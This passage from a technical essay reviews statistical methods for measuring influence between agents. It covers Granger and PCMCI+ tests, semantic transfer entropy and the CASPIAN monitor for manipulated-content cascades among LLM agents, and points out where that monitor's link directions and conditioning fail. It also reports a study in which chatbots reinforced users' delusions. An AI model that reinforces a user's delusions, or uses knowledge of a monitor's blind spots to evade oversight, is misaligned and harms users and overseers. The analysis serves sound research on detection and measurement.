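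Causation entropy, from the previous section, starts with an empty set and adds causes, while PCMCI+ starts with all the candidates and removes some. In October 2026, Runge corrected the rule for ending stage 1, because the stage could end too early. He reports that the correction doesn't affect his numerical results or the proof that the method finds the right links when every independence test is correct.

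PCMCI+ still assumes that the data include every common driver. *Causality for Earth Science* (2024) describes a variant, LPCMCI, for data with hidden ones.

In the pricing experiment, all firms choose at the same time and see only earlier prices, so any direct link that PCMCI+ reports between two prices in the same round must be false. Same-round links from prices to demand are real, but they come from the formula that calculates sales, not from an agent's decision.

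Lee and Park kept a link if either the Granger test or PCMCI+ found it. They also describe PCMCI+ as a cross-check on the Granger links, but this rule undermines that purpose, because a false Granger link stays in the graph even when PCMCI+ doesn't find it. Suppose each method finds a false link in 5% of unlinked pairs. If their errors are independent, keeping links found by either method gives false links for 9.75% of those pairs, while keeping only links found by both gives 0.25%. If the methods always make the same errors, both rates are 5%. The actual rates probably fall between these two cases, since both methods use the same prices and the same trend could produce false links in both.

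The union, which keeps links found by either method, includes more real links than the intersection, which keeps only those found by both. If each method independently detects 70% of real links, the union detects 91% and the intersection 49%. The union is reasonable for deciding which links to test by replay, but the intersection better supports a claim that one agent influences another. Lee and Park report that the methods agreed for most pairs of variables. This result would be more informative if it separated agreement that a link exists from agreement that it doesn't.

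They did not use PCMCI+ for three firms, saying that only three price series remained. But three series are enough for the method, and it can condition on the third firm as a common driver.

### Delusional statements in chatbot conversations

An F-test on ordinary regressions doesn't suit yes-or-no labels well. The equivalent test for these labels fits two logistic regressions, which predict the log-odds of a "yes", and compares how probable the observed labels are under each. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to study influence between people and chatbots.

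The dataset contains 390,447 messages from 19 people, many of them collected through a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them. A language model labelled each message according to whether it endorsed a delusion, using the three preceding messages as context. It labelled 15.3% of the human messages and 28.6% of the chatbot messages as delusional. A majority of three human raters agreed with 67% of the delusional labels it gave to human messages, and it found 80% of the human messages that the majority considered delusional. For chatbot messages, the figures were 75% and 82%.

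For human messages, the model is

log-odds of a delusional message = α + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂,

where z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier delusional messages and z₂ that of the person's own. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Each z follows

zₜ = e^(−λ) (zₜ₋₁ + uₜ),

where uₜ counts the new delusional messages from that source since the target last wrote, and λ sets how quickly their influence fades. The coefficients α and β vary between participants, while each λ is the same for everyone. Instead of choosing a number of lags, the researchers let the data determine the rate of decay.

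Removing the influence of chatbots on humans made the model fit significantly worse (likelihood-ratio statistic 2,988, p < 0.001). But with 180,921 human messages, even a small improvement is significant. Including this influence raised the log-likelihood by 1,494 nats, or about 0.012 bits per human message. That is about 2% of the labels' entropy, which is 0.617 bits before any prediction.

The table gives the average coefficients and half-lives that Mehta and colleagues report. The odds multipliers, calculated from those values, describe how one extra delusional message affects the target's next message and its third message after that influence begins.

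| Influence | Coefficient β | Half-life (target's turns) | Odds multiplier, next message | Odds multiplier, third message | Average contribution (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 3.5 | 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on human | 1.25 | 0.81 | 1.7 | 1.10 | 0.38 |
| Chatbot on itself | 1.25 | 2.52 | 2.6 | 1.74 | 1.09 |
| Human on themselves | 1.01 | 2.40 | 2.1 | 1.53 | 0.39 |

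Mehta and colleagues conclude that humans influence chatbots strongly but briefly, while chatbots influence humans more weakly but for longer. Humans do have the stronger initial influence, but the coefficients exaggerate the difference. The coefficients differ by a factor of 4.5, while the immediate effects on the log-odds differ by a factor of about 2.4, because the equation for z reduces each influence once before it first acts. By the third message, the chatbot's influence is larger, but both are small.

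Averaged over all messages, the chatbot's influence on the human is 0.38 and the human's influence on the chatbot is 0.24, but the confidence intervals overlap. The chatbot average is higher because chatbots produced more than twice as many delusional messages. A single delusional message has a larger estimated effect when it comes from the human. Added up over all later turns, it raises the chatbot's log-odds by about 1.6, while one from the chatbot raises the human's by about 0.9.

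Some of the link from chatbot to human could come from labelling errors. The classifier read the preceding messages, so a delusional reply from the chatbot may have made the classifier more likely to label the person's next message as delusional. Even independent errors can create a false link, as in the earlier example of misclassified positions, because a chatbot that echoes the person provides further evidence of what the person believed. The model also resets all influence to zero at the start of each conversation, although people remember earlier ones.

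Mehta and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They describe dependence over time as necessary but not sufficient for causal influence, and note that their model treats the labels as free of error. Their sample had relatively severe delusional episodes, so the results may not apply to other users. They did not model the effect of a chatbot refusing or correcting a delusion. They ran no experiment because deliberately prolonging someone's delusions would be unethical. Researchers studying conversations between language-model agents don't face that obstacle and can use replay.

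### Fitted opinion weights

An analyst can also assume a rule for how agents form opinions and estimate its parameters, instead of testing each link. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fitted two classical rules to discussions among five agents. The agents started from positions ranging from strongly positive to strongly negative and spent 20 rounds discussing a deliberately neutral question, "What kind of person is Noah?" A sentiment classifier turned each message into a number.

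The DeGroot model makes each agent's next opinion a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t).

The weights for each agent are zero or positive and add up to 1. Wᵢⱼ is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and Wᵢᵢ is the agent's self-trust. The Friedkin–Johnsen model adds a pull towards the agent's initial opinion:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Sᵢ Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − Sᵢ) xᵢ(1).

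Sᵢ is the agent's susceptibility. At 1, the initial opinion has no lasting pull, and at 0 the agent always returns to it.

In groups where all five agents ran the same model, He and colleagues obtained these averages:

| Model | Self-trust, DeGroot | Self-trust, Friedkin–Johnsen | Susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.237 | 0.267 | 0.823 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.340 | 0.198 | 0.899 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.199 | 0.311 | 0.905 |
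| Mistral Large | 0.143 | 0.272 | 0.979 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.865 |

A GPT-4o mini agent gave its initial opinion an average weight of about 18%, compared with 2% for Mistral Large. But the self-trust rankings depend on which rule is fitted. Qwen2.5 had the highest self-trust under DeGroot and the second lowest under Friedkin–Johnsen.

The weights between agents were even less stable. In a group with one agent of each model, DeepSeek V3 gave Qwen2.5 a weight of 0.756 under DeGroot and 0 under Friedkin–Johnsen. The difference must come from the discussions or from uncertainty in the estimates, because DeepSeek V3's estimated susceptibility was 1, which makes the two equations identical for that agent. He and colleagues used a different prompt for each rule, reminding agents of their initial opinions only for Friedkin–Johnsen. They report no error bars and caution that the results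 depend on the starting positions.

The estimated weights are likely to be very uncertain because they can't be identified once the agents agree. If all five agents have an opinion of 0.4, any set of weights that adds up to 1 predicts 0.4 for the next round. If everyone agrees after one exchange, only that exchange is informative. It provides one equation per agent, but each agent has four free weights, so many sets of weights fit perfectly. DeepSeek V3's groups had by far the smallest errors under both rules, but a close fit doesn't show that the weights are right.

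The DeGroot model is a Granger regression with one lag, all the other agents included, and restrictions on the coefficients. Its weights are easier to interpret than an F statistic. The restrictions reduce the amount of data needed, but they also rule out negative influence. If an agent systematically contradicts Y, Y would have a negative coefficient in that agent's Granger regression, but the DeGroot fit cannot give Y a weight below zero. A weight of zero can therefore mean no influence, opposition, or too little information to separate Y from the others.

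Repeated runs would show which differences between agents are stable. *Belief Coevolution in a Social Network* (2026) tests how much of the variation in agents' influence on their neighbours comes from the agents, and how much from the network or the statement under discussion. If the agents' share is near zero, there is little reason to call any of them a leader.

Another solution is to set the peers' opinions experimentally. *ValueFlow* (2026) changes the values expressed in the messages that an agent receives and measures the change in its reply. The agent's susceptibility is the slope of a regression between the two. Because the experimenter chooses the inputs, they vary even when agents left to themselves would have agreed.

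## Measuring influence in text with a language model's probabilities

The pricing and opinion studies in the previous section turned each message into a number or a label, so their tests could not use anything the coding left out. A language model can avoid this problem because it gives a probability to any piece of text. An analyst can calculate how probable X's actual next message is with and without Y's earlier messages as context. Leonardo Goodall, Andrea Luppi and Pedro Mediano named the difference semantic transfer entropy in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (June 2026).

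Earlier researchers applied transfer entropy to features of the text. In *Information-Theoretic Measures of Influence Based on Content Dynamics* (2013), Greg Ver Steeg and Aram Galstyan represented Twitter messages as mixtures of topics and tested whether one user's topics predicted another's. In *Network toxicity analysis* (2024), Kiddle, Törnberg and Trilling scored social-media posts for toxicity and mapped which users' toxic posts predicted other users' toxic posts. Neither method would detect that X had adopted Y's argument if the topic and tone stayed the same.

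An analyst could instead use a neural estimator, such as DINE for directed information or TREET for transfer entropy, which trains neural networks on the record under study. These estimators avoid sorting data into bins, but they work on numerical series, so the analyst would first have to convert the messages to embeddings. A conversation of 200 turns is also very little data for training a network. Semantic transfer entropy needs no such training because it uses an existing language model, which already predicts text from earlier text. Bai equates next-token prediction with Granger's kind of inference, on the grounds that it relies on statistical patterns over time and not on logical reasoning.

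### Scoring a message twice

The model that does the scoring is separate from the speakers. Goodall and colleagues mainly used Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model. Like other language models, it splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. For each message by the target X, the procedure has four steps:

1. Put the conversation in order, up to and including X's message.
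2. Let the model use all the earlier text, and record the probability it gives to each token of X's message.
3. Mask Y's recent messages and record the probabilities again. The masked words stay in place, but the model cannot draw on them directly when it predicts X's message.
4. Add up the differences in log probability and divide by n, the number of tokens in X's message.

As a formula,

score = (1/n) Σ [ log₂ p(xᵢ | earlier text) − log₂ p(xᵢ | earlier text with Y masked) ],

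where xᵢ is the i-th token of X's message, and the earlier text includes the tokens of that message before xᵢ. The average over X's messages is the semantic transfer entropy from Y to X, in bits per token. Messages from X and from third parties stay visible both times, so this is a form of conditional transfer entropy. "Recent" means within a fixed window, and Y's older messages also stay visible.

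Suppose X and Y are screening a job application. X writes that it is inclined to accept, Y replies "His references are forged", and X answers "Reject: forged references." The probabilities below are invented.

| Token in X's answer | Probability, Y visible | Probability, Y masked | Difference (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 0.50 | 0.25 | +1 |
| : | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| forged | 0.40 | 0.0125 | +5 |
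| references | 0.50 | 0.25 | +1 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.80 | −1 |

The total is 6 bits, so the answer is 64 times more probable with Y's message than without it. Dividing the total by the five tokens gives a score of 1.2 bits per token. The full stop has a negative difference because Y's message makes the model assign more probability to X continuing with an explanation. Whole messages can have negative scores for the same reason, so a single score means little unless it is averaged with many others.

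Most of the 6 bits come from "forged", a word that X repeats, and only one bit comes from the decision to reject. An X that replied "Accept: forged references don't matter" could score just as high. The rate per token also depends on length. If X had added 20 tokens of standard text whose predictability didn't depend on Y's message, the score would fall from 1.2 to 0.24 bits per token, although Y's effect on the decision would be the same. The total for each message is therefore worth reporting as well as the rate per token.

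### Errors in the scoring model

True transfer entropy depends on the probabilities with which X really chooses its words, and the scoring model only approximates them. Any approximation costs extra bits on average. Write L₁ for the extra cost per token when Y is visible and L₀ for the extra cost when Y is masked. Then, on average,

measured score = transfer entropy + L₀ − L₁.

If L₀ and L₁ are equal, they cancel. But a language model is trained on complete text, and it may predict badly when an analyst hides part of a conversation from it. Suppose Y has no influence on X, L₁ is 0.6 bits per token and L₀ is 0.9. The measured score is then 0.3 bits per token, and a longer log would not reduce it. A misrecorded history can produce a similar false score, but here the error is in the model's predictions.

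These losses differ between scoring models, so the scores do too. Goodall and colleagues advise using the same model for every condition in a study. If X runs on an open model, the analyst can improve on a general-purpose scorer by scoring X's messages with that model, using X's saved context and sampling settings. The probabilities with Y visible are then the ones X used, so L₁ is zero. The masked probabilities may still differ from those X would have used if Y's message had never arrived.

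### Masking or deleting the source

Deleting Y's messages instead of masking them would also change how the model processes the messages that remain. If Y asked "Are the references genuine?" and X answered "No", deleting the question makes "No" look like a reply to whatever came before it. Every later message also moves to a new position, which changes how the model represents it. The change in score would then mix Y's direct contribution with these side effects. Goodall and colleagues mask the source in dialogues for this reason.

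They delete it when the texts do not respond to one another. In one experiment, they took 325 claims from student essays, each with exactly two supporting premises, and measured how many bits per token the premises provided about the claim. They also calculated the synergy between the premises using partial information decomposition. When they repeated the analysis with masking, the results were very different:

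| Average over 325 claims (bits per token) | Deletion | Masking |
|---|---|---|
| Information from the first premise | 0.84 | 6.68 |
| Information from the second premise | 0.82 | 6.51 |
| Information from both together | 1.34 | 6.74 |
| Synergy | +0.32 | −0.09 |

Masking inflated each of the three information scores by more than 5 bits. Much of the inflation cancels out in the synergy calculation, but enough remained to change the sign of the average, so with masking the researchers would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether premises add information in combination. The two methods agreed on the sign of the synergy for only 41% of individual claims.

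Goodall and colleagues attribute the inflation to models' sensitivity to token position. A masked premise still takes up space, so the claim comes later in the sequence than it does when the premise is deleted. They argue that dialogue scores cannot have this problem, because both scores of a message come from sequences of the same length.

This argument is not fully convincing, because Goodall and colleagues' formulas for the masked essay scores also subtract one masked result from another on the same sequence, with every position fixed. If their calculation followed those formulas, the effect of a change of position would largely cancel and could not explain an inflation of 5 bits. The inflation may instead occur because the model predicts very badly when a mask hides nearly everything before the claim, which would raise L₀ in the equation above. That could happen in a dialogue too, especially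 near the start, where the model has little other text to use.

Masking has a second weakness. It stops X's new message from drawing on Y's words directly, but X's message can still draw on them indirectly, through the messages in between. Suppose Y writes "Use supplier B", a third agent replies "Agreed", and X announces an order from B. "Agreed" does not name a supplier, but the model processed it with Y's message unmasked, so its internal representation of "Agreed" may contain the supplier's name, and X's message can draw on that representation. If so, the masked prediction is too good and Y's score is too low. In a conversation between two speakers, X's own earlier replies can leak information in the same way. Goodall and colleagues acknowledge the leak and expect it to be smaller than the distortion in the essay experiment, but they did not measure it.

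### Flexible and rigid speakers with a single author

The first test of the measure used 3,000 artificial dialogues about art, politics, food, science or morality. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, wrote each dialogue as 20 turns between two speakers who began on opposite sides. The prompt described each speaker as either cognitively flexible (able to adapt to new information) or rigid. There were 500 dialogues with two flexible speakers, 500 with two rigid ones and 2,000 with one of each. Goodall and colleagues scored turns 6 to 20 with a window of five turns.

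In the mixed dialogues, the score from the flexible speaker to the rigid one was 0.51 bits per token, compared with 0.45 in the other direction. The ordering was the same with two other scoring models, Phi-3-mini (0.39 against 0.35) and Mistral-7B (0.44 against 0.40). The difference is small, less than a fifth of a standard deviation in all three cases, but with 2,000 dialogues it is well beyond what chance would produce.

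The measure did not reliably detect the trait that the prompt described. Flexible people scored higher as sources, although the prompt defines them as responding more to what others say, which should raise their scores as targets. The published averages imply that replacing a rigid listener with a flexible one raised the score by about 0.03 bits when the source was flexible and lowered it by about 0.02 bits when the source was rigid. The overall effect of the listener's style was barely significant with Llama (p = 0.032) and not significant with Phi-3-mini or Mistral (p = 0.84 and 0.54).

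One explanation is that a rigid speaker repeats itself. Its latest message adds little to what the rest of the conversation already reveals, just as an agent that always reports heads provides no information in a transfer entropy test. A flexible speaker concedes points and raises new ones, which gives the other speaker's replies something new to depend on. This would be a real difference in the text, but it would reflect how varied the speaker's messages are rather than how far anyone changed their mind.

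The larger limitation is that no two agents interacted. GPT-5-nano wrote each dialogue in a single generation, with both speakers' personalities in the same prompt. The second speaker's lines depend on the first speaker's, because the model reads what it has already written. But when the model wrote an objection, the prompt also indicated how the other speaker was meant to take it, and the model could have planned both sides in advance. The prompt and any such plan are common drivers of the two speakers, whereas separate agents normally learn about each other only through messages. Goodall and colleagues present the experiment as a controlled proof of concept, and add that the generated text may have surface regularities that match the labels without any real difference in flexibility. They chose scoring models from other families than GPT-5-nano to avoid circular results, but this does not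 remove the common drivers.

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) pairs different language models and compares each model's messages with those it writes when talking to a copy of itself. Claude Haiku, for example, drew its partners towards describing themselves as AI, using boldface and ending the conversation. The comparison changes the partner, so it shows the effect of the partner as a whole but not of any particular message. The conversations also became more repetitive as they went on, with a shrinking range of words and more overlap between successive turns. A semantic transfer entropy score could then fall simply because X's own earlier messages already contained the words that Y's would otherwise have supplied.

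### Why persuaders scored so much higher

The second test used conversations between people. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Persuasion for Good*, collected 1,017 online dialogues in which one participant tried to persuade another to donate part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. Goodall and colleagues analysed the 300 dialogues that Wang and colleagues had labelled by hand, with a window of 16 turns. Their average scores, in bits per token, were:

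| Scoring model | Persuader to persuadee | Persuadee to persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.70 | 0.05 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1.70 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.61 | 0.12 |

With the whole conversation visible, Llama needed about 4 bits per token to predict either speaker's messages. Masking the persuader's messages raised this to about 5.7 bits for the persuadee, while masking the persuadee's messages made almost no difference for the persuader. Wang and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so differences in personality cannot explain the gap.

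Goodall and colleagues probably mislabelled a variable in the accompanying regression, which adjusts for the length of the target's message. They describe the variable as the target's role, so its coefficient of −2.24 bits for persuadees would make persuadees the less influenced side. The coefficient agrees with the averages only if the variable records the source's role.

A large gap is plausible, because the persuader sets the topic. "I have, actually" is hard to predict without the question "Have you heard of Save The Children?", whereas a sales pitch makes sense even without the replies. But the score from persuadee to persuader seems oddly close to zero. Persuadees in these dialogues ask for a website or the size of a typical donation, and the persuaders answer them, so the questions should help predict the answers. In the artificial dialogues, where two speakers argued on equal terms,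 scores in both directions were around half a bit.

How the dialogues were divided may account for part of the gap. The five sample dialogues on the dataset's Hugging Face page contain 18 to 21 messages each, but the analysis covered 10,785 "exchanges", or about 36 per dialogue. These exchanges are probably sentences, since Wang and colleagues labelled the conversations sentence by sentence. If so, a persuader who wrote three sentences in one message counted as speaking three times in a row, and the persuader's own previous sentence would usually be the best predictor of the second and third. Persuaders also wrote more, at 23 words per message against 16. The regression adjusts for the length of the message being tested, but not for how much text the mask removes.

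Speaking order may also matter. The persuader opens all five sample dialogues, so in these dialogues the effect of being the persuader can't be separated from the effect of speaking first. When the model predicts the persuadee's first message, it has no earlier message from the persuadee to condition on, and all its context about the topic comes from the persuader. When it predicts the persuader's next message, it can still condition on the persuader's opening.

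Because the persuader goes first, masking could also distort the score. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean, and predict poorly when they cannot use them. Masking the persuader's recent messages can hide these tokens, but masking the persuadee's never does. This would raise L₀, and therefore the score, only in the persuader-to-persuadee direction.

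With a window of 16, this could happen in roughly the first 16 of a dialogue's 36 exchanges. An inflation of 5 bits per token in those exchanges, as large as in the essay experiment, would add more than 2 bits to the average, which exceeds Llama's entire gap of 1.65 bits. There is no evidence that the effect was that large, and there may have been none. Many models place a special marker before the first word. This marker belongs to neither speaker, so the mask as defined would leave it visible, and it could serve the same purpose as the opening tokens.

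Goodall and colleagues do not report whether they included such a marker, and they do not separate the persuader's role from speaking order. The PyPI page for their software package, *Python Semantic Information Dynamics*, does not settle the matter, because it lists a choice between deletion and masking for the decomposition but not for transfer entropy. The replications cannot settle it either, because all three models scored the same dialogues under the same kind of mask. The artificial dialogues largely avoided the problem, since the opening fell inside the five-turn window for only one of the 15 scored turns.

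Comparing early with late exchanges would be a simple way to check whether hidden opening tokens produce much of the asymmetry. If they do, the asymmetry should shrink sharply once the opening has left the window. In new conversations, an analyst can avoid this possible confound by starting each one with a short neutral line that belongs to no speaker and is never masked. With language-model agents, the analyst can also easily have the other agent speak first in half the conversations.

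### Influence on wording and on decisions

Persuadees with high semantic transfer entropy scores did not donate more often, although they should have if the scores measured persuasion. In a regression that adjusted for age, personality and values, a rise of one standard deviation in the persuader's score multiplied the odds of a donation by 0.97 (95% confidence interval about 0.74 to 1.27). This interval rules out a strong relation but not a moderate one. Scores computed with Phi-3-mini and Mistral had no significant relation to donations either.

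The donation data may also contain errors. Goodall and colleagues give the average donation as $39.74, while Wang and colleagues report $0.35, with each donation capped at the participant's payment for the task. A few wrong amounts would not affect the regression much, because it used only whether a person donated, but the discrepancy is a reason to check the outcomes before relying on the result.

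Practical information about how to donate did predict donations. Each additional instance was associated with about 1.28 times the odds of donating. Wang and colleagues had found the same link and suggested that clear instructions make it easier to give, or that people who already intend to give ask how. Conversations with donation information had lower transfer scores than those without it. The same was true of five other tactics, including personal stories and appeals to the charity's credibility. None of the ten tactics was associated with a significantly higher score.

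Goodall and colleagues found a similar pattern in 133 sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps clients find their own reasons to change. The score from therapist to client was 0.76 bits per token in the 110 sessions that experts rated as high quality and 1.62 in the 23 they rated as low quality. Clients also talked somewhat less about changing when the score was higher (a correlation of −0.175). The other two scoring models gave results in the same direction, but with Phi-3-mini the difference between high- and low-quality sessions was not quite significant (p = 0.055).

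A therapist who asks "Did you drink this week?" makes the next answer easy to predict without changing the client's mind. A coordinating agent that sends other agents forms to fill in could score high for the same reason, while an agent whose single remark reversed the group's decision might score much lower. An analyst interested in the decision should therefore test it as a separate variable, or sum the bits over only the tokens that state it. In the forged-references example, that means reporting the 1 bit for "Reject" separately from the 5 bits for "forged".

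## Scoring every pair of agents during a run

To score a conversation with a language model's probabilities, an analyst has to run the model at least twice on every message, and once more for each additional source. Monitoring agents while they work requires a faster method. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that updates a score for every ordered pair of agents after each turn, without extra calls to a language model. The program added 84 to 287 milliseconds to turns that took 13 to 30 seconds, an increase of less than 1%.

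CASPIAN is meant to detect cascades, in which false or manipulated content spreads as agents reuse one another's output. Venkatesh and colleagues call its scores "causal influence", but they use the term to mean that data from one agent improves predictions of another beyond what the second agent's own history allows.

### From log entries to vectors

CASPIAN converts each log entry into an event with five parts: a source agent, a target agent, a channel, the content, and a short vector of numbers that represents the content. There are four channels:

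- communication, for messages between agents
- memory, for reading and writing stored notes
- tool, for tool calls and their results
- execution, for runtime data such as response time, token counts and errors.

If Y posts a message to a group of five agents, the program creates four events, one for each other agent that could see it. It then applies a mask that discards events between agents that the system's design does not connect. The mask resembles an exposure graph, but it records which links are possible, not what reached each agent's context.

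For each source, target, channel and turn, the program averages the events into a source signal u and a target signal v. Its record of the target's past, h, is an exponential moving average of earlier target signals:

h(t) = (1 − α) h(t − 1) + α v(t),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly older turns fade. The score for turn t uses h(t − 1), so the target's current signal is not part of its own history.

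A moving average is quick to update, but it blurs the order of past events. In the earlier price cycle, two past labels were enough to remove the false link between the agents. Predicting the same labels linearly from a moving average with α = 0.5 leaves at least three quarters of their variance unexplained, so the false link could return.

### The Gaussian-copula estimate

The score is the conditional mutual information I(u; v | h). Counting combinations is hopeless when u, v and h are vectors, so CASPIAN uses a formula for Gaussian variables after transforming the data. Ince, Giordano and colleagues (2016), in *A statistical framework for neuroimaging data analysis based on mutual information*, developed this kind of estimate for brain recordings. It has three steps:

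1. Rank the values of each variable from lowest to highest.
2. Replace each rank with the value that a standard Gaussian variable would have at that rank. With nine observations, the lowest becomes −1.28, the middle one 0 and the highest 1.28.
3. Calculate the covariances of the new values and put them into the Gaussian formula.

A copula describes how the ranks of several variables are related, regardless of each variable's own distribution. Mutual information depends only on the copula, so the second step does not change its true value. The third step assumes that the variables are related in the way jointly Gaussian variables are.

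The ranking matters because a correlation alone reveals little about mutual information. *Lower Bounds on Mutual Information* (Foster and Grassberger, 2010) showed that the minimum mutual information implied by a given correlation depends on how each variable is distributed. The transformation gives every variable the same known distribution.

For vectors, the formula is

I(u; v | h) = ½ log₂ [ |Σ(u, h)| |Σ(v, h)| / ( |Σ(h)| |Σ(u, v, h)| ) ],

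where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix of the listed variables. CASPIAN gives recent turns more weight in these covariances, and it adjusts the matrices slightly so that the calculation stays stable.

When u, v and h are single numbers, three correlations are enough. Suppose the source and target signals have a correlation of 0.6, the source signal and the target's history 0.5, and the target signal and its history 0.8. Without conditioning,

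I(u; v) = −½ log₂(1 − 0.6²) = 0.322 bits.

To condition on the history, replace 0.6 with the partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after removing what h predicts about both signals:

(0.6 − 0.5 × 0.8) / √[(1 − 0.5²)(1 − 0.8²)] = 0.2 / 0.520 = 0.385.

The score is then −½ log₂(1 − 0.385²) = 0.116 bits, so the target's history accounts for nearly two thirds of the original 0.322 bits. If the correlation between the source signal and the history were 0.75 instead of 0.5, the history would account for all 0.322 bits.

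Venkatesh and colleagues also describe the score as the dependence between the source signal and the part of the target signal that h fails to predict. Read literally, this is a different calculation that removes the history from the target signal but not from the source signal, giving a correlation of 0.333 and a score of 0.085 bits. However, they describe their implementation as using the covariances of all three variables, which suggests that the intended score is 0.116 bits.

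### Errors from the Gaussian assumption

For two variables, the copula estimate can be too low but not too high, apart from sampling error. It is exact only if the transformed variables are jointly Gaussian. *Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* gives an extreme counterexample, in which one variable always has the same size as the other but a random sign. The correlation is zero, so the Gaussian formula gives 0 bits, although either variable reveals the other except for its sign. (*Mutual Information Estimation via Normalizing Flows* (2024) uses it to show how large the gap can be.)

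Ince and colleagues consider this lower bound crucial for a test statistic, because it means a wrong assumption about the data can't produce a falsely high value. But the guarantee doesn't cover conditional information, which is a difference between two such estimates. Suppose X's signal tends to be high whenever its history h was far from average, in either direction. Y has read X's earlier messages and behaves the same way, but X ignores Y. The two signals have a correlation of 0.5, but neither is correlated with h, because the high and low histories cancel out. The formula therefore subtracts nothing for the history and gives 0.208 bits from Y to X. The true conditional information is 0, since the history fully explains the correlation between the signals.

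### Where the direction comes from

Ince and colleagues use earlier values of the source when they apply their estimate to transfer entropy, but CASPIAN takes the source and target signals from the same turn.

*The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) expresses the information that two complete records share as the sum of transfer entropy in each direction and a same-time term called instantaneous information exchange. The same-time term is symmetric, so it gives no direction. CASPIAN's score is closer to this term than to transfer entropy, although it conditions on the target's past but not the source's.

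The direction of a CASPIAN link therefore comes from the sender and recipient in the log. In a debate, X and Y may post to each other at the same time. Suppose their current signals have a correlation of 0.6, and each agent's current signal correlates at 0.8 with its own history and 0.5 with the other's. Both directions score 0.116 bits, although neither agent had read the other's new message when it wrote its own.

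If Y sent a message and X did not, the labels rule out influence from X to Y through that message. They show only that the message was delivered, so evidence that it affected X has to come from v. Venkatesh and colleagues say that the communication score concerns the target's later response, but their definitions treat u and v as the two sides of a single event with one piece of content. If v described the message X received rather than X's reply, even a message that X ignored could score high.

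CASPIAN also leaves other agents and shared inputs out of the conditioning set, so a common driver can produce a false link, as the news feed did in the earlier example. Venkatesh and colleagues argue that conditioning on the target's history reduces false links caused by shared prompts and common tasks. That works only to the extent that the shared input has already affected the target's behaviour in the same channel, so it can't account for a document that arrives this turn. The execution channel has a similar problem, since an overloaded server can slow several agents at once.

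### How well CASPIAN detects cascades

Venkatesh and colleagues tested CASPIAN on 727 scenarios from two benchmarks, TAMAS and ACIArena. Of these, 558 contained manipulated content and 169 were ordinary tasks. They ran each scenario in four multi-agent frameworks (AutoGen, CrewAI, MetaGPT and LLM Debate), which gave 2,908 traces, or logs of complete runs. Most of the experiments used GPT-5.4.

Their main measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of manipulated traces that a detector flags against the share of ordinary traces it flags, as the flagging threshold changes. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen manipulated trace scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, if two manipulated traces score 0.9 and 0.4 and two ordinary ones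 score 0.5 and 0.2, the manipulated trace scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

In an ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces parts of a system, they tried other ways of scoring influence:

| Influence score | AUROC (95% interval) | Detected at a 5% false-alarm rate | Detected within five turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.748 (0.729–0.767) | 53.4% | 57.5% |
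| Mutual information, no conditioning | 0.797 (0.780–0.814) | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| Full conditional transfer entropy | 0.908 (0.898–0.918) | 75.2% | 69.6% |
| Complete CASPIAN system | 0.906 (0.895–0.917) | 79.0% | 74.3% |

Conditioning raised AUROC the most, from 0.797 to 0.908. The complete system's faster score did about as well as full conditional transfer entropy on AUROC and better on the other two measures. Recording memory and tools as well as messages also raised AUROC, from 0.806 to 0.883.

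Venkatesh and colleagues resampled individual traces as if they were independent, but each scenario appears four times, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The gap between conditioned and unconditioned scores is large enough that it would still be clear with wider intervals.

Other figures are harder to reconcile. With GPT-5.4 on LLM Debate, AUROC is 0.915 in the comparison with rival detectors but 0.875 in the comparison of language models. The lower figure fits the detailed results for that framework, which range from 0.858 to 0.894. If it is right, CASPIAN would still beat the best rival, which scored 0.802, but by less. In one group of 30 traces, 80.4% were reportedly detected within five turns, but 24 traces would be 80.0% and 25 would be 83.3%. Averaging over repeated runs could produce that figure, but the trace counts include no repeats.

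### Why detection does not validate the links

To detect a cascade, CASPIAN puts the scores in a table with a row for each source and a column for each target. It tracks the table's two largest singular values, which measure the strength of its two main patterns, and checks whether a strong enough path runs through the system.

Swapping a table's rows and columns reverses every link but leaves the table's singular values unchanged. The strongest path also keeps its strength if the list of possible links is reversed too. A version of CASPIAN that got the direction of every link wrong would therefore have the same detection results. Cosine similarity, which has no direction, still reached an AUROC of 0.748.

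The program also rescales the table before this step, dividing each score by

√(source's outgoing total × target's incoming total + ε),

where ε is a small constant. Suppose a system has only two agents, with scores of 0.5 bits from Y to X and 0.01 bits from X to Y. After rescaling, both links are almost exactly 1, and the fifty-fold difference disappears. Differences between links can survive in larger groups, but doubling every score still changes almost nothing.

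If the totals are the row and column sums of the same table, as the definitions suggest, the largest singular value is always 1 when ε is negligible, and a detector based on that value alone could do no better than chance. But in the published ablation, that detector has an AUROC of 0.827. Either ε was large enough to matter or the program calculates the totals differently, so anyone reusing the method should check the code.

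### Naming the origin of a cascade

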